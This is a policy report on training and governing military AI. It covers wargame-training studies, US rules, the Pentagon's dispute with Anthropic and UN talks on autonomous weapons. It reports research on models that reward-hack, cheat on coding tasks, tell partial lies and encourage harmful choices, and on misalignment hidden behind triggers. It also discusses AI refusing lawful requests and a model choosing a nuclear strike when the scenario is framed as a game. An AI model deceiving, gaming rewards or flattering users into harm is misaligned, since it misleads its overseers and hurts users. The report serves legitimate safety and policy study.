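Neither study tested whether a model trained this way gives better military advice. A reward for total welfare would have no effect in a two-player zero-sum wargame, because the total never changes. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that cooperation brings no benefit in such games. Designers would first have to change the game so that both sides lose from a wider war. They would also have to avoid training an agent that always cooperates, since an opponent could exploit it.

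Training for good conduct can carry over much more widely when it uses realistic conversations instead of small games. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests outside the training set, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The 44 tests included MACHIAVELLI.

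In a stricter experiment, they used only conversations about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. When they instead rewarded a model for general helpfulness, using the same conversations as in the first experiment, it did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. Since the subject matter was the same, the difference came from what they rewarded.

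Good conduct also seemed to protect the model against later harmful training. These are the losses, in points out of 100, after training on bad medical advice:

| Test | Model without the reinforcement learning | Model trained on good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical) | 35 | 31 |
| HealthBench Professional (medical) | 30 | 21 |
| Misalignment | 36 | 8 |
| Questions about alignment | 46 | 7 |
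| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 27 | 16 |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the model in the first column had no reinforcement learning at all, so it missed more than the conversations about conduct. A long period of ordinary training might have given some of the same protection. The model trained on good conduct also refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday conversations instead of 1.5%. OpenAI ran the study on its own models, partly with internal tests.

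An army could plausibly add such conversations to a model's wargame training. Nobody has tested whether spending 5% of training on good conduct would offset the 95% spent on winning battles.

### Similar tasks with opposite results

Small differences in the training environment can also change which models learn to do harm. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users wanted approval for something unwise. In one example, a 23-year-old who hoped to become a fashion model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin. After training, a Llama model told this user, "Go for it!" The training did not require such answers, since a model could also please users with a warmer tone or by asking them questions.

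The researchers measured how much more each model encouraged these users than more cautious ones. In one environment, the chatbot acted as a therapist whose instructions described the user's vulnerabilities, and larger models did less harm. The correlation between size and harm was −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. In another, a general assistant had to infer what the user wanted from the style of the message, and larger models did more harm (+0.81). Larger models also did more harm in the third environment, which was about politics (+0.72).

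To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general assistant's environment step by step. Giving the assistant the role of a therapist was enough to stop harm from increasing with model size. The results came close to those for the original therapist only after the researchers also added descriptions of the users and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seemed better at heeding an explicit warning, but also at picking up a subtle hint that a user wanted approval.

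Testing the models beforehand gave little warning. Three of the Qwen models treated the two kinds of user alike at first, then began to treat them differently during training. MACHIAVELLI scores did not predict this kind of harm in any of the three environments. Earlier safety training offered some protection in the therapist environment, where two medium-sized models without it did about as much harm as the smallest chatbots.

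This study measured behaviour on the training task, so it does not show that strategies carried over to other behaviour. It does suggest that an army could not rely on one wargame having proved harmless to approve a similar one. Two games could have the same map and scoring, but one might give the model the role of a legal adviser while the other tells it only that its commander wants to win. A larger model might behave better in the first game and worse in the second.

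### A skill or a character

One explanation for why training on bad medical advice makes a model worse at following unrelated rules is that training can change a model's general character as well as its skill at a task. Marks and colleagues proposed a version of this idea, the persona selection model, in 2026. In their account, a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of people. Later training brings out one of them, usually a helpful assistant. If that training rewards conduct typical of a different character, the model may take on that character's other habits too.

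The circumstances of an act matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model's behaviour is 90% that of a careful staff officer and 10% that of a ruthless schemer. Training then rewards the model for an act that one character is more likely to commit than the other.

| Rewarded act | Officer would do it | Schemer would do it | Schemer's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a commander about losses | 5% | 90% | 67% |
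| Bluffing in a game that allows it | 80% | 90% | 11% |

The last column uses the same arithmetic as the false alarms. For the lie, the probability that the player is a schemer is (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%. Lying about losses is therefore strong evidence of a schemer, while bluffing in a game is almost no evidence. Training does not perform this calculation, but the example shows how a model could learn to bluff without becoming dishonest.

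Some evidence supports the idea. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found patterns inside a model that correspond to toxic characters, and that strengthening them increased misconduct across many tasks. Other researchers found that training on bad advice weakened patterns linked to a helpful assistant, and that restoring those patterns improved the model's behaviour.

But a model's character is probably not uniformly good or bad. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models on many safety tests, the average correlation between two tests was about 0.11, so a model that did well on one test was only slightly more likely to do well on another. The results of the hidden-role games are also hard to explain by character alone, because the model told fewer outright falsehoods but more partial lies. It seems to have learned a way to conceal the truth, while its overall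 tendency to mislead stayed roughly the same.

This explanation is moderately reassuring for wargame agents. Ordinary tactics such as feints and ambushes should have little effect on a model's character if the model treats them as moves in a game. Rewarding the model for bombing a hospital or deceiving its own commander would be riskier, because a careful officer would refuse to do either.

### Telling the model that misconduct is allowed

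If the meaning of an act affects what a model learns from it, trainers can try to change that meaning. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training to do what they do not want it to do later. For example, someone training a model on tasks with flawed scoring might instruct it to exploit any flaw it finds. When the model cheats, it is following an instruction, so the cheating is weaker evidence of a dishonest character. The trainers remove the instruction after training.

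According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, Wichers and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way misbehaved less once the instruction was removed. In Anthropic's study, a similar prompt reduced the wider misconduct that came with reward hacking. The method takes little effort because it changes only the prompt, and trainers do not have to find every loophole first.

This technique would be easy to apply to a wargame. The prompt could state that the battle is simulated, that the rules permit deception and surprise attacks, and that the model should never use either against the people it works for. No published study appears to have tried this with a wargame.

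*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, leaving it to appear only when the context contains certain triggers. A model might then pass every test written as an ordinary conversation but misbehave when a prompt resembles those it was trained on.

The risk that strategies learned in games will carry over is unusually serious for military models, because a real crisis looks much like a wargame. Both may begin with a map, a list of forces, an enemy move and a deadline. A chatbot trained on wargames may never receive such a prompt when answering emails, but a model advising a headquarters would receive one whenever a crisis began. Testers should therefore give the military model briefings that closely resemble its training games, label some as exercises and others as real, and check whether its advice changes with the label.

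## Limits set by the United States and by AI companies

The Pentagon itself wrote most US rules on military AI, and Congress wrote a few. The companies that supply the models have added other limits. In 2026 one of them, Anthropic, went to court over what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that insists on keeping its limits.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never been clearly defined. Some vagueness is useful, because a ship's crew can't approve each shot at a salvo of missiles, while a unit hunting lorries far behind the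 front may have time to look at each lorry. Even when there is time, the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

The testing requirements are more specific. Developers have to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must show that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, the weapon has to stop or request an operator's input before continuing.

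Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Both reviews include the Pentagon's top policy official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a crewed ship against missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when a military need is urgent.

The directive applies to weapons, so it does not require these reviews for software like Agent Network, which proposes targets but leaves the strike to people. The directive is also an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association still described the 2023 version as current.

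### The ethical principles and the 2026 strategy

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles that cover all its uses of AI, including decision support:

- **Responsible:** people use judgement and remain accountable for what the AI does.
- **Equitable:** developers take steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are transparent and auditable.
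- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and testers check it for those uses.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

The principles are broader than the directive but weaker, because they do not come with an approval process like the directive's two reviews.

The AI strategy of January 2026, which launched Agent Network and Swarm Forge, mentions neither the principles nor the directive. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy does not mention ethical use. The strategy's section on "Responsible AI" forbids models with "ideological 'tuning'" and directs the Department of War to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The department gave its officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract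 for AI services.

"Any lawful use" leaves the laws of war in force but removes limits that go beyond them. Defense One notes that the strategy doesn't explicitly rescind the older policy on human control, and warns that commanders may interpret the two differently or ignore the older one. The strategy orders officials to align existing AI guidance with it and calls for removing "blockers" in areas such as testing, certification and contracting. Because Directive 3000.09 does not come from statute, the strategy's Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it, but there is no public evidence that it has.

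In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects tension between the new contract language and the safety limits that companies commonly put on commercial models. It suggests that some suppliers may have to offer separate products to military and civilian customers.

### What Congress has required

Congress can make limits that a defence secretary cannot waive, and it usually does so in the annual defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The nuclear provision concerns how a president's decision is carried out, so it would not prevent a president from asking a language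 model whether to launch.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the act for fiscal year 2027 would do much more. According to the Arms Control Association, it would turn the directive's review process into law and specify what human judgement requires. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Outsiders investigating a mistaken strike currently lack such reports.

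The draft would also prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Whether this covers an AI system that only recommends a launch depends on how lawyers read "decision". The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The office that would test these systems may struggle to do so, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

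None of this was law at the beginning of December 2026. The House passed its version of the act by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, as Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before, in protest at the war in Iran. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that negotiations on the act were in their final stage in early December and that party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill.

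If Congress does not finish this year's act by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Democratic majorities start again, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Senator Jack Reed, whose bill with Senator Chris Coons supplied most of the committee's AI text, is in line to chair the committee, so the text could return even if this year's act fails or omits it.

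### What the companies promised

Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Two of its senior executives wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

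OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024. It then removed those words but still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm others. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones.

Anthropic also loosened its terms but kept two prohibitions. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The company's contracts forbade "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". RedState, a conservative news site, reports in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic allowed weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

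Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described the limits differently, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). RedState's account fits better with the two prohibitions at the centre of the court cases.

### The break with Anthropic

The dispute escalated after a US operation abroad. Press reports submitted to the court by Anthropic identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. RedState reports that Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in the operation, and that defence officials then doubted they could rely on the model.

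These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as reported by the blog Bot Mutiny in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

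According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the government banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Yet Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that American forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. This casts some doubt on the claim that Claude was too risky to keep, although a military cannot replace software immediately and Trump had allowed six months to phase it out.

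### Two laws, two results

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had used two laws to make the designation. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation under a military procurement law and to the wider bans. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

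| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Lin | Granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, but sped up the case |
| 27 August | Judge Lin | Struck down the other designation and the wider bans |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act by 2 votes to 1 |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. The procurement law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the 2018 act covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The act also covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" how a product works. Anthropic argued that Congress used "manipulate" to mean sabotage, but Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, decided that the word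 also covers training a model to refuse certain tasks, even with "noble intentions".

The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused some government requests. These included questions from researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic later resolved these problems and that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, send updates.

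Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the act to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and this disagreement did not come from the wording of the laws. Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public views on AI safety, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

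Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

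By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. Unless it rehears the case and reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider bans. The contractual prohibitions that began the dispute remain Anthropic's policy, but they no longer limit much of what the Pentagon does, since Michael says it does not use Claude for war.

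### Who should decide

Part of the Pentagon's case is that voters elect the president and Congress, who answer for how the armed forces fight, but did not elect Anthropic's managers. Michael welcomed the September ruling by writing that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, takes a more moderate position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses.

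There is also a practical concern that a model can refuse a task in the middle of an operation, whereas a factory that objects to a war can refuse to sell shells but can't stop one in flight. If a model wrongly refused one lawful request in 1,000, a headquarters making 5,000 requests a day would get about five wrongful refusals a day. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

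Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The first argument is about engineering, which a developer may understand better than its customer. An aircraft engine maker that knew its engine failed at high altitude would be right to forbid high-altitude flights, even if the law allowed them. The case for letting a developer set limits is weaker for surveillance, because Anthropic's knowledge of its model gives it no special authority over what the law should allow.

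Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That statement doesn't bind the next secretary, and the Pentagon and Anthropic could still disagree about particular weapons. A drone that searches an area chosen by a commander involves a human and may satisfy Directive 3000.09, but Anthropic could reasonably call it fully autonomous because no person picks the target.

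These positions conflict less than one might think from the lawsuits. A government can insist on unrestricted use and buy from another supplier if a company refuses to sell on those terms. The harder issue is whether the government may also exclude that company from other firms' contracts. Henderson's objection is strongest here, because a supplier that faces such a penalty for refusing isn't free to refuse. The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in whether a contractor's software contains a model that may refuse its orders, but a requirement to disclose and test the model would address much of that concern.

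Tests would not find every refusal. In the crisis experiments, Claude Sonnet often refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike but chose to strike when the researcher presented it as a move in a board game. Officers therefore can't be sure that a model will help with a lawful task, nor can its developer be sure that it will refuse a forbidden one.

### The rules hardly touch training

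None of these rules limits what a designer may reward in a wargame. They mostly concern the finished system and its uses.

| Rule | Who can change it | What it requires of training on games |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Nothing specific, though the finished weapon must pass tests |
| Ethical principles | The Pentagon | Transparent and auditable methods and data |
| 2026 strategy | The Pentagon | No limits, and it calls for more simulation |
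| Senate draft for 2027 | Congress, if it passes | Nothing specific, though it adds tests and records of target selection |
| Anthropic's two prohibitions | Anthropic | Nothing, since they concern how customers use Claude |

Rules about finished systems can still catch some harmful strategies. Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy might expose an agent that exploits an error in its simulator, but they are less likely to expose an agent that undervalues something the testers also forgot to measure, such as the risk of a wider war.

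When the government has addressed training directly, it has mostly objected to restrictions. The 2026 strategy rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'", and the D.C. Circuit treated training a model to refuse tasks as a possible supply-chain risk. These positions could discourage the training in good conduct that protected models in OpenAI's experiments. Suppose a developer trains a wargame agent never to attack hospitals. A hospital can lose its legal protection if fighters use it as a base, so the agent might refuse a lawful strike. The developer would have to choose between a stricter model and one that meets the "any lawful use" requirement.

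Decision-support tools receive the least scrutiny. AGAMOTTO, a US Army prototype, leaves civilians out of its scoring. Because it gives advice and does not fire weapons, Directive 3000.09 does not require any senior official to examine that scoring before a lieutenant uses its plans.

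## International talks on military AI since 2013

In 2013 governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. They have met there since 2014 but have not yet agreed on a binding rule. Governments began discussing AI that advises commanders later, mostly in other forums, and have so far made only political promises about it.

### A convention that works by consensus

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its specific rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 parties, while the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 111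 in May 2026.

The parties to the convention decide by consensus, so 127 supporters cannot outvote one opponent. This gives the large military powers a reason to take part, because nobody can impose a rule on them, but it also lets any of them block a rule for everyone else. The convention has produced no new law regulating a type of weapon in 30 years, according to a Guardian report relayed in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. A 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions gave up on consensus and agreed a separate treaty in 2008.

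### From a first meeting to agreed elements

After two years of informal meetings, the parties decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

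In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in CCW, 2025). An instrument can be any agreed document, from a treaty to a list of good practices. Leaving its nature open let governments work on the contents while they still disagreed about whether to be bound by them.

Support for turning the draft into a treaty then grew. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 such states.

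The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The description excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and timing. It would therefore not cover a Ukrainian drone that flies itself to a lorry its pilot has chosen, or software like Agent Network if a commander chooses among its proposed targets.

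The line is less clear when many machines work together. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have qualified, because the battery can fire without the data. The final text requires only that the parts operate together. Sari argues that a sensor or an analysis program might now count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could supply one with data, and might then need the legal review that states give new weapons. If he is right, the same targeting software could fall outside the description when it advises an officer but inside it when it supplies data to a drone that attacks by itself.

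The word "identify" could instead narrow the definition. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports objections to the word when the chair put it back into the draft in January. If a weapon has to identify, select and engage targets to meet the definition, a government might argue that a drone choosing from a list of vehicles already identified by people is not covered, because it only selects and engages them.

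### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

The approach under discussion in Geneva would have states prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the others. Few governments object in principle, because a weapon that cannot be used lawfully is already illegal. But governments disagree about which weapons belong in the prohibited group.

The September elements say most about regulation. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the conference documents, states should:

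- operate the weapons under responsible human command and control
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation
- be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible
- guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias in operators

The elements also state that responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine. These measures address some real failures. For example, limiting where and how long a drone can operate reduces the number of civilian lorries it can attack by mistake, even if its software does not improve. But words such as "feasible" leave much to the judgement of the army using the weapon.

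The ICRC regards the other part as unfinished. It told the conference that the experts had merely restated general principles of the laws of war because they could not agree on what to prohibit and restrict. Besides its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, it wants to ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. This second ban had broad support, but the final elements do not include it.

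In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed a further limit, under which autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature". A tank falls into this category, but a school becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it. Software can learn to recognise the shape of a tank, but to judge whether a school is a target, it would have to work out what people are doing inside. The proposal would prevent autonomous weapons from making the judgements they are most likely to get wrong. It would also rule out attacks that are lawful today, such as one on a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, which is one reason a military might resist it.

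### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened on 16 November 2026, with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling for a binding instrument that included "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026)). Governments brought very different plans, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the result:

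| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference documents | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 days a year |
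| Adopted decision | An instrument whose nature is open | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 days a year |

The conference ended on 21 November. It asked the experts to write the instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be, and to set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. The experts must also consider whether those laws need to be codified or developed, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

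The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word and that the parties had settled on "elaborate" instead, according to The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*. Some news outlets missed the distinction. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), for example, reported that the parties had agreed to open formal negotiations.

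Whether the mandate says "negotiate" may make little difference to the daily work. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, expects the process to require intensive negotiation whatever the mandate calls it, and Thöni said the result could be binding, non-binding or a mixture (Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*). But a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled that the parties were writing a treaty. Instead, the experts have to agree by consensus to recommend one, so a government that objected to "negotiate" in 2026 can block the recommendation in 2028.

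The mandate is still a step forward from 2023, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself, not just its elements. They have two years but only 20 days of scheduled meetings. The first session begins on 1 March 2027.

### Who objected

ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles. The Guardian, as reported by Antena 3, mostly blames Russia, which it says used delaying tactics from the first day. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had not acted in good faith, whereas the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept. These diplomats are not neutral, but the US proposal partly supports their account, because it asked for a weak document rather than an end to the talks.

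Russia had already raised a procedural objection at the parties' meeting in November 2023, when it objected to the presence of observers and the whole meeting then had to take place in informal mode, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. In 2026 the conference failed to adopt its agenda or rules of procedure, so it could not formally review how the existing protocols were working. On the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president because several states outside the convention had been kept out of the negotiations.

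Some states that opposed a treaty did not oppose the talks. The Guardian lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that develop AI weapons and preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO states, China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. These statements are hard to reconcile for France and Germany, unless both preferred a non-binding agreement but would accept a protocol.

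Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said that Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch complained that it did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules, according to Yeni Şafak. These assessments can all be right, because Nakamitsu was comparing the result with a collapse of the talks, which was a real possibility that night, and the campaigners with the treaty they had expected to start writing.

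### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few governments cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4.

On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft resolution calling on the convention's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December.

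A vote for this resolution does not commit a state to joining a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in August, and 98 midway through the Review Conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The figures measure different things, because some UN members are not parties to the convention and not every supporter had spoken by the middle of the week. The vote and both counts still indicate a large majority, and a minority that includes the states with the most advanced weapons.

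### Promises that cover decision support

The weapons convention is hard to apply to a planning tool or a system like Maven, because neither attacks anything by itself. Several other agreements do cover such software.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It covers military AI in general, including decision support. Among other things, endorsing states say they will have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, give each system well-defined uses, test it throughout its life, train personnel to avoid automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures closely resemble the Pentagon's ethical principles.

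The first version of the declaration also asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The version that states endorsed in November 2023 left this request out. Because of the word "informing", the request would have covered a language model that recommends a nuclear strike to a president as well as a machine that launches one.

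The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose support among governments has shrunk:

- **The Hague, February 2023:** about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action.
- **Seoul, September 2024:** about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". China did not.
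- **A Coruña, Spain, February 2026:** only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the final text. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine did, but neither the United States nor China did.

The number of signatures may have fallen partly because the texts became more specific. But the A Coruña text was still non-binding and mostly about human responsibility, testing and training for personnel, so its demands were modest. The American absence also fits the Pentagon's move in January 2026 towards "any lawful use" of AI.

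In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. A year later, despite opposition from the United States and Russia, the Assembly adopted another resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

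In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two governments had said so together. The commitment required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning otherwise and neither can check what the other's software does. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president who approved a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still be complying with it.

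In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". At the Geneva conference in November, the US delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week, the Guardian reported.

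An incident channel could help with a problem from the crisis simulations, in which no model ever sent its opponent a message saying that a strike had been an accident. If an American drone attacked a Chinese patrol boat because its software had misidentified the boat as a target, a call within minutes might persuade Beijing to wait before responding. But Chinese officers would know that the American government could make the same call if it had ordered the attack. The explanation would be more convincing if the United States could quickly share the drone's records, but armed forces are usually reluctant to do this.

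| Instrument | Scope | Legal force | Training of AI and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons convention, September 2026 elements | Lethal autonomous weapons | None yet, with binding status to be decided from 2028 | Measures against bias in data and models, nothing on rewards |
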